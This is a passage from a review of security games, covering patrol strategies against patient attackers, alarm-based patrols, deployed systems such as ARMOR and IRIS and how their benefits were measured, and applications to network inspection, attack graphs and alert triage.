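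Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability that she moves from i to j, and let $v_i$ be his expected payoff when he sees her at i. The patrol must satisfy

$$v_i\ge(1-\pi_{ij})\,U_a^u(j)+\pi_{ij}\,U_a^c(j)\quad\text{for every target } j$$

$$v_i\ge\delta\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first condition ensures that the attacker gets at least as much as he could by attacking now, and the second ensures that he gets at least as much as he could by waiting. The defender chooses the probabilities that minimize the attacker's payoffs.

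The attacker's ability to wait changes the guard's best patrol. Suppose a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, in that order, and each is worth 1 to the attacker if the guard isn't there and 0 if she is. When she is in A, she can't reach C in one move, so he attacks C and gets 1. When she is in B, she can reach any room. If he had to attack at once, she would choose each room with probability 1/3 and limit his payoff to 2/3. But he can wait for her to walk to one end, which would give him 0.93 against that patrol when δ = 0.95. Her best patrol is to stay in B with probability 0.70, which makes him indifferent between waiting and attacking and reduces his payoff to 0.85. As his patience grows, his payoff approaches 1 whatever she does.

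The second condition multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is not a linear programme, and a general solver may find a solution that is better only than others close to it. In tests by Vorobeychik and colleagues, such a solver still handled 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds. A mixed-integer version, which allows probabilities only in steps of one tenth, gave similar results but was practical only up to about 50 targets. Without discounting, their method gave the attacker a clearly lower payoff than the 2009 method of Basilico and colleagues, though the difference shrank as the number of targets grew. Adding edges to the network also helped the defender, but how evenly they were spread among the nodes made little difference.

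Real attackers may also choose how long to stay. *Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations* (Yang, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who gains something in every period until he leaves or the patroller arrives, and who is penalized if she catches him. It compares attackers who see the patroller at every node, only at their own node, or not at all.

If the attacker faces no penalty for being caught and gains a constant amount per period, he has no reason to leave before the patroller arrives, so his expected gain depends on how long she takes on average. A fixed circuit is then optimal against an attacker who sees nothing, provided every move takes one period. If he sees her only at his own node, she should visit nodes in proportion to what he gains there per period. A large penalty strengthens the case for random patrols, because even a small chance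 of an early return can deter him.

### Patrols with alarms

A sensor may alert the patroller that an attack has begun without showing exactly where. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2017) found that if the alarm never misses an attack and never sounds by mistake, her best strategy is to wait at a well-chosen place instead of patrolling, and respond when it sounds. This strategy remains optimal even if the alarm misses a fair number of attacks.

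Suppose a guard protects five rooms in a line, and a theft takes three periods. Without an alarm, a thief who sees her in room 1 can rob room 5 safely. With an alarm that sounds at the start of the theft, she can wait in room 3 and reach either end by the third period. If the alarm gives the same signal for every room, she has to guess which way to go, and she catches a thief in an end room half the time. If it shows which side he is on, she always catches him, which adding a second guard instead would also ensure.

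With several patrollers, a response also has to assign each of them a route. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, designed algorithms for this and noted that ignoring alarm signals can lead to arbitrarily poor strategies. Responding is also risky, because an intruder can use one attack to draw patrollers away from the site of another. Sless Lin and colleagues (2019) consider an adversary who does this to a team of robots. While one robot deals with the first intrusion, the others have to reposition before the adversary exploits the gap.

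### Memory and the limits of computation

Markov patrols can be much weaker than patrols with memory. Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with three targets in a line and an attack that takes four steps. A patroller who keeps walking from one end to the other returns to every target within four steps, so she always catches the attacker. But she has to remember at the middle target which end she came from. Without memory, the best she can do there is toss a fair coin. If an end target is attacked, she then has two chances to choose the right direction, and she catches the attacker with probability 3/4.

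Remembering the last few nodes may not be enough either. Brázdil and colleagues consider five nodes that are all adjacent, where attacks take two periods at two of the nodes and three periods at the others. If the patroller chooses a node at random in every period, she catches an attack on one of the first two with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. She does better by imagining two clocks that both advance every period, one cycling through the pair and the other through the remaining three nodes. In each period, she tosses a coin to decide which clock to follow. Each node's turn comes once during any attack on it, so she catches the attack with probability 1/2, which is optimal.

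To follow this plan, she has to know the time, and she may not be able to work it out from the nodes she visited recently. Brázdil and colleagues proved that no patrol based on a fixed number of recent nodes is optimal here, contradicting a claim in earlier research.

In *Regstar*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2021) proved that a patroller with a finite amount of memory can always get as close as desired to the best possible protection. Whether she catches an attack depends only on her plans for the time it lasts. Two patrol histories that end at the same node and lead to nearly the same plans for that time can therefore share one memory state, and a finite number of states covers every case.

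Finding a good patrol is still difficult. Suppose every attack takes n periods on a network with n nodes. The patroller can catch every attack only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. If there is none, the attacker can succeed with probability at least 1/n. Even estimating the game's value to within less than 1/n is therefore NP-hard. When attack times differ between nodes, deciding whether the patroller can catch every attack is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

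Brázdil and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a patrol within any chosen error ε of the optimum, but its running time grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{dn}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d^2n^2}$$

where d is the longest attack time, and the exponent may also include a constant factor. For five nodes, attacks of up to three periods and an error of 0.01, this is 1,500 raised to a power of about 225. The guarantee is of theoretical interest only.

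Patrols are far easier to compute when the patroller can move directly between any two nodes. If all attacks take the same time, Brázdil and colleagues can compute a patrol for about 7 × 10¹⁷ nodes in a fraction of a second. The patrol is provably optimal when the number of nodes is a multiple of the attack time, and they conjecture that it is always optimal.

For ordinary maps, Klaška and colleagues use Regstar, a method without such guarantees. It generates many random patrols with a fixed amount of memory, improves each one through small changes to its probabilities, and keeps the best. It allows for journeys of different lengths and for patrollers who sometimes fail to notice an attack. They used it to plan a patrol of 18 cash machines in Montreal, a problem the best earlier method could not solve. They consider handling 20 to 30 targets enough in practice, because one patroller can give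 little protection to more.

The attacker's knowledge also affects how hard it is to find the best patrol. *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019) models a guard and an intruder who both walk through a building. The intruder tries to reach his target while spending as little time as possible in the guard's view. If he knows only the probabilities of her routes, a linear programme of moderate size finds her best plan. If he can see where she is and change his route as he goes, the programme contains products of unknowns, as in the model of Vorobeychik and colleagues, and a solver may not find the best plan.

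## Deployed systems and what was measured

Since 2007, police, coast guards and park rangers have used software built on security games. Their experience shows that an agency can supply the payoffs and will follow a random schedule, but it is much harder to establish whether the schedules made anyone safer.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes two problems that the airport police brought to researchers: where and when to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which of the eight terminals to patrol with dog units. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) has a version for each problem. It began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November, and a six-month trial ended in February 2008.

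In the checkpoint version, the targets are the inbound roads and the resources are the checkpoints. The attacker may be one of several types, such as a well-financed terrorist or an amateur. An attacker of any type knows how likely each road is to have a checkpoint, and either picks the best road for him or stays away.

Police experts supplied the information used to set the payoffs. For each road and attacker type, the payoffs reflect the attacker's capabilities, the chance that a checkpoint would catch him, and the damage he could do by that route. The program also uses traffic volumes, because heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to catch.

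ARMOR produces a schedule in five steps:

1. An officer enters the number of checkpoints, the length of each time slot and the number of days.
2. For each time slot, the program builds a payoff table for every attacker type.
3. The DOBSS algorithm computes the best mixed strategy against all the types.
4. The program draws one combination of checkpoints with those probabilities and displays it.
5. The officer accepts the schedule or changes it.

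Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, and C doesn't. In a plausible solution, the checkpoints are on A and B with probability 70%, A and C with probability 15%, and B and C with probability 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time.

ARMOR lets officers force a checkpoint at a given place and time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of slots. The researchers considered this essential because police may have intelligence about a road that the model lacks. But every override changes the checkpoint probabilities. If officers forbade checkpoints on road C on half the days, its coverage would fall from 30% to 15%, and a patient attacker could notice. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one,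 but they make the final decision.

Officers rarely used the overrides, but Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, thought that offering them had been important for winning the police's confidence. The officers objected to the first dog schedules, which prescribed the patrols in too much detail, and preferred a looser schedule that left them room to respond to events.

### The systems that followed

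IRIS ("Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling") assigns US air marshals to flights. The game resembles ARMOR's but is far larger, with thousands of marshals and tens of thousands of flights. It therefore needs the scheduling algorithms described earlier. Experts might have had to supply hundreds of thousands of numbers to specify the payoffs directly, so the researchers asked them for a smaller set of parameters and automated much of the rest. After an extensive internal review, the Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot program in October 2009.

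GUARDS ("Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security") was meant to randomise many kinds of security activity at any US airport. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, was testing it at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles in December 2009. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, later described an evaluation at an undisclosed airport that might lead to nationwide use. By then the Coast Guard was scheduling patrols in Boston with PROTECT and introducing it in New York.

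The table summarises these systems and three others.

| System | Resources | Targets | Model of the attacker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARMOR** | Checkpoints and dog units | Roads and terminals at one airport | Several types, each choosing a best response | Locations for each time slot |
| **IRIS** | Air marshals | Commercial flights | Observes the defence and chooses a best response | Flights for each marshal |
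| **GUARDS** | Airport security staff | Parts of an airport | Observes the defence and chooses a best response | A random mix of security activities |
| **PROTECT** | Coast Guard patrols | Sites in a port | Quantal response | Patrol schedules |
| **TRUSTS** | Fare inspectors | Trains and stations | Riders who evade the fare when it seems worthwhile | Inspection schedules |
| **PAWS** | Park rangers | Areas of a park | Behavioural models fitted to past poaching | Patrol plans |
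| **Passenger screening** | Screening equipment and staff | Flights | Several types, each choosing a best response | Checks for each category of passenger |

It is harder to say which of these systems are running now. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that helped develop and fund ARMOR, says in a fact sheet that the Los Angeles airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard "all use" versions of it. The sheet gives no dates of use, but it discusses the COVID-19 pandemic, so it must date from 2020 or later. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) gives a more precise record. It reports ten years of use at the airport, with the original program running until 2013 and an upgrade from a supplier called Avata running from 2014 to 2017.

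In 2018, Sinha and colleagues wrote that IRIS had been in use since 2009, that PROTECT was deployed in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, and that PAWS was part of rangers' operations. The TSA was still evaluating the passenger-screening system. Sinha and colleagues wrote that TRUSTS had been evaluated on the Los Angeles Metro but did not say that inspectors had adopted it, and they did not include GUARDS in their list of deployments. MIRI's *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, an interview with the researcher who led much of this work, lists the TSA and the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department among the users. These accounts do not establish whether GUARDS or TRUSTS is in use today.

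### Why success is hard to measure

In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) write that an ideal evaluation would measure the cost of the system, the number of attacks and the damage they do. The last two are almost impossible to measure directly at an airport.

Attacks are so rare that a decade without one is very weak evidence that a security schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without attacks rises from 61% to 78%, so such a decade is only about 1.3 times as likely with the new schedule as without it.

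An attacker who gives up also leaves no record. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence means knowing how many attacks were never attempted because of the security. The model can predict deterrence if the attacker has the option of staying away. In tests with two checkpoints, one of the two modelled attacker types chose to stay away. But this result depends on the payoffs the experts chose, which real attackers may not share.

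An attacker deterred from one target may choose another. Taylor and colleagues count this as a success for the airport, since its police are responsible for a single site. A national agency would have to subtract any harm done at the new target from the benefit.

Taylor and colleagues say that switching the system on and off on different days and comparing the results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst, because the police would knowingly be using a schedule they believed to be worse. The number of travellers, the economy and world politics also change between any two periods. The police treat much of the relevant data as sensitive, including arrest statistics and the number of attacker types in ARMOR's model.

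### The evidence for ARMOR

The framework sorts tests by type, accuracy and cost. Mathematical analysis is cheap, precise and repeatable, but it depends on the assumptions in the model. Tests with real guards need fewer assumptions but are expensive and hard to repeat.

In simulations, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with uniform random ones, which visit every terminal equally often. On one Friday, uniform patrols with six dog units gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47, while ARMOR's patrols gave them 1.37 with only three units and 4.50 with six. But the researchers scored both schedules with the model ARMOR had used to optimise its own, so ARMOR's schedule was bound to do at least as well. The comparison shows how much weighting the terminals matters if the model is right, but it doesn't test the model.

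Taylor and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on particular assumptions. Quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks barely changed the checkpoint strategies. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the best coverage in the standard game depends on the attacker's payoffs, not the defender's.

The test of tie-breaking is more informative. The police's payoff was similar whether the attacker broke ties in their favour, at random or against them, so the airport's game seems to have been much less sensitive to tie-breaking than the four-target example.

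In laboratory experiments, people played the attacker in a game modelled on the airport's terminals. They tried to steal gold guarded by pirates and were paid according to their results. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition, whether the players knew nothing about the defence or knew the exact probabilities. However, uniform patrols are easy to beat, and DOBSS did much worse than the fitted defence that Nguyen and colleagues tested later.

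#### Earlier schedules and expert opinion

Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and rotated through the locations in a fixed order that an observer could learn. Under ARMOR, the police moved checkpoints during the day. In records of one shift over two weeks, one location accounted for 5% of the checkpoints in the first week and 24% in the second. This is good evidence that the new schedule was harder to predict.

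The police also began running several checkpoints at once, because their security budget had grown. Any improvement after 2007 could therefore have come from the extra checkpoints, the better schedule or both.

Expert opinion was favourable. James Butts, who led the airport police, said that the random checkpoints made travellers safer. Erroll Southers, an assistant chief, told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier and named ARMOR as one reason. Both men were assessing their own force. Israeli transport security experts who reviewed the airport also called the system a key part of its defences. Taylor and colleagues think that such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, but that their opinions are not much use for measuring the size of the benefit.

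#### Mock attackers and arrests

A red team, a group of security professionals who try to get past the defences, would provide a more realistic test. Taylor and colleagues reported no such test of ARMOR. Guards who know about the exercise may behave differently, but keeping it secret from them could get someone hurt. Testing a randomised defence also takes many attempts, because any single one may succeed or fail by luck. To distinguish reliably between a schedule that stops 60% of intruders and one that stops 40%, the red team would need roughly 100 attempts against each.

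Arrests are the most concrete evidence from the airport. In January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests. One vehicle contained 16 handguns, four rifles, another pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call the figures encouraging but not conclusive, and suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers "at a high rate".

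The figures don't show what share of weapons the checkpoints caught, because nobody knows how many passed through unnoticed. There is also no count from a comparable month before ARMOR. If the police double the number of checkpoints, they should expect to find about twice as many guns, even if they choose the locations no better than before. People who carry guns in their cars also may not intend to attack an airport. Pita, Jain and colleagues themselves say in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the arrests did not come from a controlled experiment, so they don't show that ARMOR's schedule was responsible.

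Taylor and colleagues propose a better use of such records. If stops of suspected attackers rose at checkpoints after 2007 but stayed level or fell elsewhere at the airport, the checkpoints had probably become more effective. This comparison would account for a general rise in crime, but not for the larger number of checkpoints. The police did not release the data.

### Field trials on trains and in parks

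Fare evasion and poaching are better suited to field trials, because offences happen every day and a failed defence does less harm. Sinha and colleagues report that TRUSTS was evaluated on the Los Angeles Metro, and PAWS extensively in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Their short account gives no counts or comparison groups, so it is evidence that people used the systems in the field, but not that evasion or poaching fell.

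Choosing a measure is difficult even when offences are common. On a railway without ticket barriers, a rider who cares only about money compares the fare with the expected fine. If a ticket costs $2 and the fine is $200, he buys one when the chance of an inspection is above 1%. A schedule that raises the chance from 0.5% to 1.5% on every journey would persuade all such riders to pay, leaving inspectors with nobody to fine. Another schedule might send inspectors to the stations with the most evasion, where they would issue many fines without changing anyone's behaviour. The second schedule would look better if judged by the number of fines, although the first does more to reduce evasion.

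A fair trial would measure evasion separately, by checking the tickets of a random sample of riders under each schedule. It would also have to run long enough for regular riders to notice the change.

Counts of poachers' snares can mislead in the same way. The figures below are for an imaginary area of a park.

| | Snares set | Share found | Snares found | Snares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual patrols** | 60 | 1/3 | 20 | 40 |
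| **Better patrols, poachers unaffected** | 60 | 2/3 | 40 | 20 |
| **Better patrols, some poachers deterred** | 30 | 2/3 | 20 | 10 |

In the second case, rangers find twice as many snares although poachers set as many as before. The patrols still help, because a removed snare can't catch an animal. In the third case, poachers set half as many snares and only a quarter as many remain, but rangers find the same number as under the usual patrols. A change in the number of snares found, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show by itself whether poaching has fallen or whether the patrols have failed.

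To test whether PAWS can predict where poachers set snares, rangers could put equal effort into patrolling areas it rates as high-risk and low-risk, then compare the number of snares found per kilometre. This would avoid much of the bias in ordinary patrol records, but it would show only whether the predictions are good.

To test whether the new patrols reduce poaching, a park would have to assign some areas at random to the new patrols and others to the old ones. Rangers would later search all the areas equally thoroughly. They would also need to search neighbouring areas, since poachers may have moved there.

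### The claim of $100 million in savings

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) states that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. The paper proposes using these games to oversee AI systems and mentions the figure in passing as evidence of the method's record. One of its four authors is Milind Tambe, whose research group built the security-game systems.

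They don't show the calculation, but they cite two cost-benefit studies. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten research products developed for the Coast Guard. Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) covers airport patrols and air marshals. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues collect the results of this research programme in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (2022). Each benefit below is the median estimate after subtracting costs.

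| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **ARMOR** | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| **PROTECT** | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| **IRIS** | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |

The three benefits total about $594 million, well above the claimed "over $100 million". ARMOR and PROTECT account for only $64.5 million of this, so the total exceeds $100 million only if IRIS is included. Slides from a 2022 Harvard course similarly list savings of $30 million from ARMOR and $35 million from PROTECT, along with an unquantified benefit from IRIS. The claim also describes all the benefits as savings, which is accurate only for ARMOR.

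#### How the ARMOR figure was calculated

Maya's slides itemize the ARMOR estimate, which assumes that the airport police needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards, with a quarter of the work paid at overtime rates.

| Source of benefit | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Two fewer teams, regular pay | $2.02 million |
| Two fewer teams, overtime pay | $1.01 million |
| Additional drug seizures | $0.13 million |
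| Additional weapon seizures | $0.015 million |
| **Total** | **$3.18 million** |

Over ten years, this comes to $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after costs. A simulation that varied the uncertain inputs gave a median of $29.0 million.

About 95% of the benefit comes from halving the number of teams, and the slides give no source for that figure. A halving is hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' report that the police were running more checkpoints after ARMOR than before. Perhaps the police would otherwise have needed four teams for the same level of security, and the simulation in which three dog units outperformed six would support this. In that case, the police would have avoided extra spending rather than cut their budget.

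The sensitivity analysis in the slides varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but not the number of teams. If ARMOR saved no teams, the remaining benefits would exceed its costs by only about $0.4 million over the ten years. Even that surplus depends on an apparent error in the slides, which give a value of $1,000 for each of 15 extra drug seizures a year but list the total as $130,000 instead of $15,000. With the smaller figure, ARMOR would have cost about $0.8 million more than it returned. Any money saved would also have gone to the airport police, who work for the city of Los Angeles, not to the US government.

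#### How much security is worth

Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify PROTECT's benefit as a reduction in vulnerability. The $35.5 million figure is an estimate of what better protection was worth, not a reduction in Coast Guard spending. It covers six years of past use and four years of expected future use.

IRIS appears to belong in the same category, since ARMOR is the cost-saving one of the two technologies that Farrow and von Winterfeldt studied. They report that, "given the rationality assumption", analysts can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level. In economics, such an assumption usually means that an agency buys security until the last dollar it spends brings a dollar's worth of benefit. Analysts can then infer from the agency's spending what a little more security is worth to it.

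Critics dispute that the air marshal programme is worth its cost. An article in Vox put that cost at more than $1 billion a year and estimated that each dollar brought less than ten cents of benefit. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* examined an alternative that would cut the service's funding by 75% and spend much smaller sums on cockpit barriers and a programme for flight deck officers. If better scheduling is worth only a tenth of what the agency's spending implies, the $530 million figure for IRIS falls to $53 million.

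The evaluators were also close to the systems they evaluated. CREATE carried out the studies with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, which had also paid for much of the original research. Reviewers outside the team assessed the work favourably. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they examined, though they acknowledge that estimating benefits was the hardest part. For the Coast Guard study, staff chose the products partly because they expected a large impact, and Maya notes that the selection was not representative of the department's research.

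## Inspecting computer networks, alerts and audit records

Organisations receive far more network traffic, security alerts and access records than their staff can examine. An intruder who learns what they don't examine can exploit that, much as a thief exploits a guard's rota. *From physical security to cybersecurity* (Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) proposes applying security games to such problems. Most of the standard terms in these games have a counterpart in computer security.

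| Term | At an airport | In a computer system |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Terminal or flight | Server, database or patient's record |
| **Resource** | Guard or dog unit | Packet inspection, analyst's hour or audit |
| **Schedule** | Outbound and return flight | Alerts that one analyst can handle in a shift |
| **Coverage probability** | Chance that a guard is present | Chance that someone examines the packet, alert or record |
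| **Attacker** | Terrorist or smuggler | Intruder, or an employee who misuses access |

Randomising inspections is easier on a computer network than at an airport, because a program can draw a new random number for every packet. Committing to a policy that attackers can learn also suits computer security, where specialists distrust any defence that works only while its design is secret. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) compares a good audit policy to a cryptographic algorithm, which should protect people even when its design is public.

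Other parts of the model fit less well. An inspection may miss an attack even when it examines the right packet. The standard game can account for this by adjusting the payoffs, but a packet may pass several inspection points on its way to a server. Intruders also tend to work in steps, for instance moving from a stolen laptop password to a file server and then a database, so the targets are linked.

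The defender may not know all of the attacker's options either. Airport police know which roads lead to the terminals, but a network administrator doesn't know every flaw in her software. Finally, protection can burden legitimate users. Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as well as its addresses, slows the network, so the defender has to decide how much inspection is worth the delay.

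### Watching the routes to a server

In the basic inspection game, an intruder sends a malicious packet from the internet to a server. He chooses a path through the network, and the defender chooses k links to inspect. She catches him if any of those links is on his path. The game is zero-sum, and its value is the probability that she catches him.

Let c be the smallest number of links that someone would have to cut to isolate the server. A set of c links that does this is a minimum cut. If k is at most c, the value of the game is

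$$V=\frac{k}{c}$$

The defender can guarantee this much by finding a minimum cut and inspecting k of its c links, chosen uniformly at random. Removing all the links in the cut would isolate the server, so every path the intruder can take to it includes at least one of them. The defender therefore inspects a link on the intruder's path with probability at least k/c.

The intruder can limit her chance of catching him to the same figure. By a theorem of the mathematician Karl Menger, there are c paths to the server that share no links. Each link belongs to at most one of these paths, so her k inspections can cover at most k of them. If he picks one of the paths at random, she catches him with probability at most k/c.

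Suppose the internet connects to three switches, each switch connects to two gateways, and each gateway connects to the server. Each shortest path uses three of the 11 links. If the defender inspects one link chosen at random, she catches an intruder on a shortest path with probability 3/11, or 27%. Choosing at random among only the three links from the internet raises this to 33%, and choosing between the two links into the server raises it to 50%, the value of the game. A third gateway would make the network more reliable but would reduce her best chance to 33%, because at least three links would then have to be cut to isolate the server.

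Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied an earlier version of this game, in which the evader represents drug traffickers and the inspector represents the forces trying to stop them. The inspector has one inspection point, and an inspection of link e detects the evader with a known probability $d_e$ if he uses that link. The solution is again a minimum cut, but each link now counts as $1/d_e$ links:

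$$V=\frac{1}{\min_{\text{cuts } C}\ \sum_{e\in C} 1/d_e}$$

The inspector divides her time among the links in the best cut in proportion to $1/d_e$. She spends more time at links where detection is harder, so she catches the evader with the same probability at each. The max-flow min-cut theorem, a weighted version of Menger's result, guarantees that the evader can hold her to this probability by randomizing among paths so that he uses no link too often.

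Imperfect detection can change where the defender should look. In the 11-link network, suppose inspections succeed 90% of the time on every link except one into the server, where encryption reduces the rate to 40%. Each link counts as one divided by its success rate, so the two links into the server total 1/0.9 + 1/0.4 = 3.61, and the three links from the internet total 3/0.9 = 3.33. The defender should now inspect the links from the internet, where she catches the intruder with probability 0.30, compared with 0.28 at the server.

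The server may still be the better choice, because the formula can't account for a route that is missing from the defender's map. If one of the switches has a forgotten wireless access point, an intruder can use it to avoid all three links from the internet, but he still has to pass through a gateway.

#### Sampling busy links

Network operators can rarely examine every packet on a link. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003) models an operator who examines a sample of the packets on chosen links, within a total budget. The intruder chooses a path, or only an entry point if the network fixes the route from there.

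If the intruder can choose the path, the argument for the basic game still works if each link is weighted by its traffic. Suppose the operator can examine B packets per second, and let M be the smallest total traffic on any set of links that separates the intruder from the server. If B is at most M, she can catch a malicious packet with probability B/M by examining a fraction B/M of the traffic on each link in the set whose total traffic is M.

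Suppose the links into the server carry 6,000 and 4,000 packets per second, every other cut carries more than 10,000, and the defender can examine 500 packets per second. She samples 5% of the traffic on each link, or 300 packets on the first and 200 on the second. If she examined 250 on each, the intruder would use the busier link and she would catch him only 4.2% of the time. If an attack needs 20 packets and examining any one of them exposes it, 5% sampling catches it 64% of the time.

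Vaněk, Yin and colleagues model a network with several entry points and computers of different importance, and limit the delay that inspections may cause. Inspections along one route have diminishing returns. Examining half the packets at one point catches half the malicious ones, but examining half at a second point catches only another quarter. This property, called submodularity, allows a fast algorithm to approximately solve a simplified, zero-sum version of the game with a guaranteed limit on the error. Baïou and Barahona (2016) also give fast algorithms for a network interception game. They then consider a version in which a different owner controls each link and its checkpoint may fail to detect an intruder.

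*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) also uses minimum cuts, but in a more complicated game. The defender's system tags suspicious data as it moves through a computer and analyses how programs use it. The defender can't tell malicious flows from harmless ones without a resource-intensive analysis, and the game isn't zero-sum. A minimum cut of a network built from the system's information flows still yields a Nash equilibrium.

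### Attacks in several steps

An attack graph shows what an intruder has to do at each step and what he tries next if a step fails, whereas a path through a network shows only where he goes. The graph consists of facts, such as "the intruder has access to the network", and actions. Each action needs certain facts to be true and makes others true if it succeeds. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues give an example with five actions in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*. In this example, network access is worth 100 to the intruder and database access is worth 1,000.

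| Action | Chance of success | Cost | Gives access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a malicious email | 0.23 | 2 | Network |
| Exploit a flaw in the firewall | 0.27 | 5 | Network |
| Exploit a flaw in the database | 0.45 | 5 | Database, from inside the network |
| Build a list of likely passwords | 1.00 | 11 | Nothing by itself |
| Try the passwords | 0.21 | 9 | Database, from inside the network |

We can find the intruder's best plan by working backwards. Trying the passwords is worth 0.21 × 1,000 − 9 = 201, or 190 after paying for the list. Once he is inside the network, he should attack the flaw in the database first and use the passwords only if that fails. This is worth 0.45 × 1,000 − 5 + 0.55 × 190, or about 550. Exploiting the firewall is therefore worth 0.27 × (100 + 550) − 5, or about 170. He should start with the email and turn to the firewall only if the email fails. The whole attack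 is worth about 279, and he reaches the database roughly a quarter of the time.

Trying the firewall first would be worth slightly less, 278. Durkota and colleagues proved that among actions with exactly the same effects, the intruder should first try the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This rule explains the order and lets their algorithm skip many inferior plans, although it doesn't apply to actions that might touch a decoy. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard. On a graph with 36 actions, their algorithm took about seven minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a general planning program.

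The defender in this game protects the network by adding honeypots, decoy machines that end the attack if the intruder touches one. In a case study of a small business network, the database was worth 5,000 and the server 2,500, but the best use of a single decoy was to copy the server. The server was a bottleneck on the way to the database, so a decoy there helped protect both. The second decoy copied another bottleneck, the gateway for remote users, and the database was copied only when the defender had three decoys. Placing decoys at random roughly doubled the defender's expected loss.

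Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) argue in *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* that many existing tools do not account for attackers who adapt to new security measures. The attack-graph game accounts for this because the attacker makes a new plan after each change to the network.

The inputs are easier to obtain than in many security games. Scanning tools can list the known flaws in a network and build the graph automatically, and public severity scores can help estimate how likely each action is to succeed. But the case study used random costs for the intruder's actions. To see how much such guesses matter, Durkota and colleagues tested plans based on incorrect inputs. When every probability, cost and reward could be wrong by up to 30%, the avoidable loss with six decoys averaged about 17% of the loss the defender expected. Errors in the success probabilities did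 the most harm, and errors in the intruder's costs hardly mattered.

This is encouraging, but the test left out the most worrying kind of error, a flaw that is missing from the graph because nobody has reported it. The test changed the numbers attached to known actions and kept every estimated probability between 5% and 95%, so the defender always knew what the intruder could try.

### Which alerts to investigate

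Intrusion-detection software flags suspicious activity, but most of its alerts are false alarms. In the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, the software raised alerts, but staff missed them among all the others. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues worked with US Air Force experts to model this problem in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day, and automatic screening still leaves thousands for human analysts.

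A common policy is to investigate the most serious alerts from the most important systems first. An intruder who knows this can attack a less important system. Suppose headquarters produces 10 alerts per shift and a supply depot produces 30, and one analyst can investigate 10 in total. A missed attack causes a loss of 10 at headquarters and 6 at the depot.

| Policy | Headquarters alerts investigated | Depot alerts investigated | Intruder attacks | Expected loss |
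|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most important first** | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 | Depot | 6.0 |
| **All alerts equally likely** | 2.5 of 10 on average | 7.5 of 30 on average | Headquarters | 7.5 |
| **Best mixture** | 5 of 10 | 5 of 30 | Either | 5.0 |

The best mixture is the levelling solution from the standard game, with false alarms added. The analyst can't tell which alert is real before investigating, so every harmless alert at the depot makes an attack there harder to find.

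Schlenker and colleagues' full model is a zero-sum game with many analysts. An alert category c combines a system with a level of severity, and $N_c$ is the number of alerts in it. If analyst r investigates $n_{c,r}$ of them on average and recognises attack method m with probability $E^r_m$, the chance of detecting an attack that raises an alert in that category is

$$d_{c,m}=\sum_r E^r_m\,\frac{n_{c,r}}{N_c}$$

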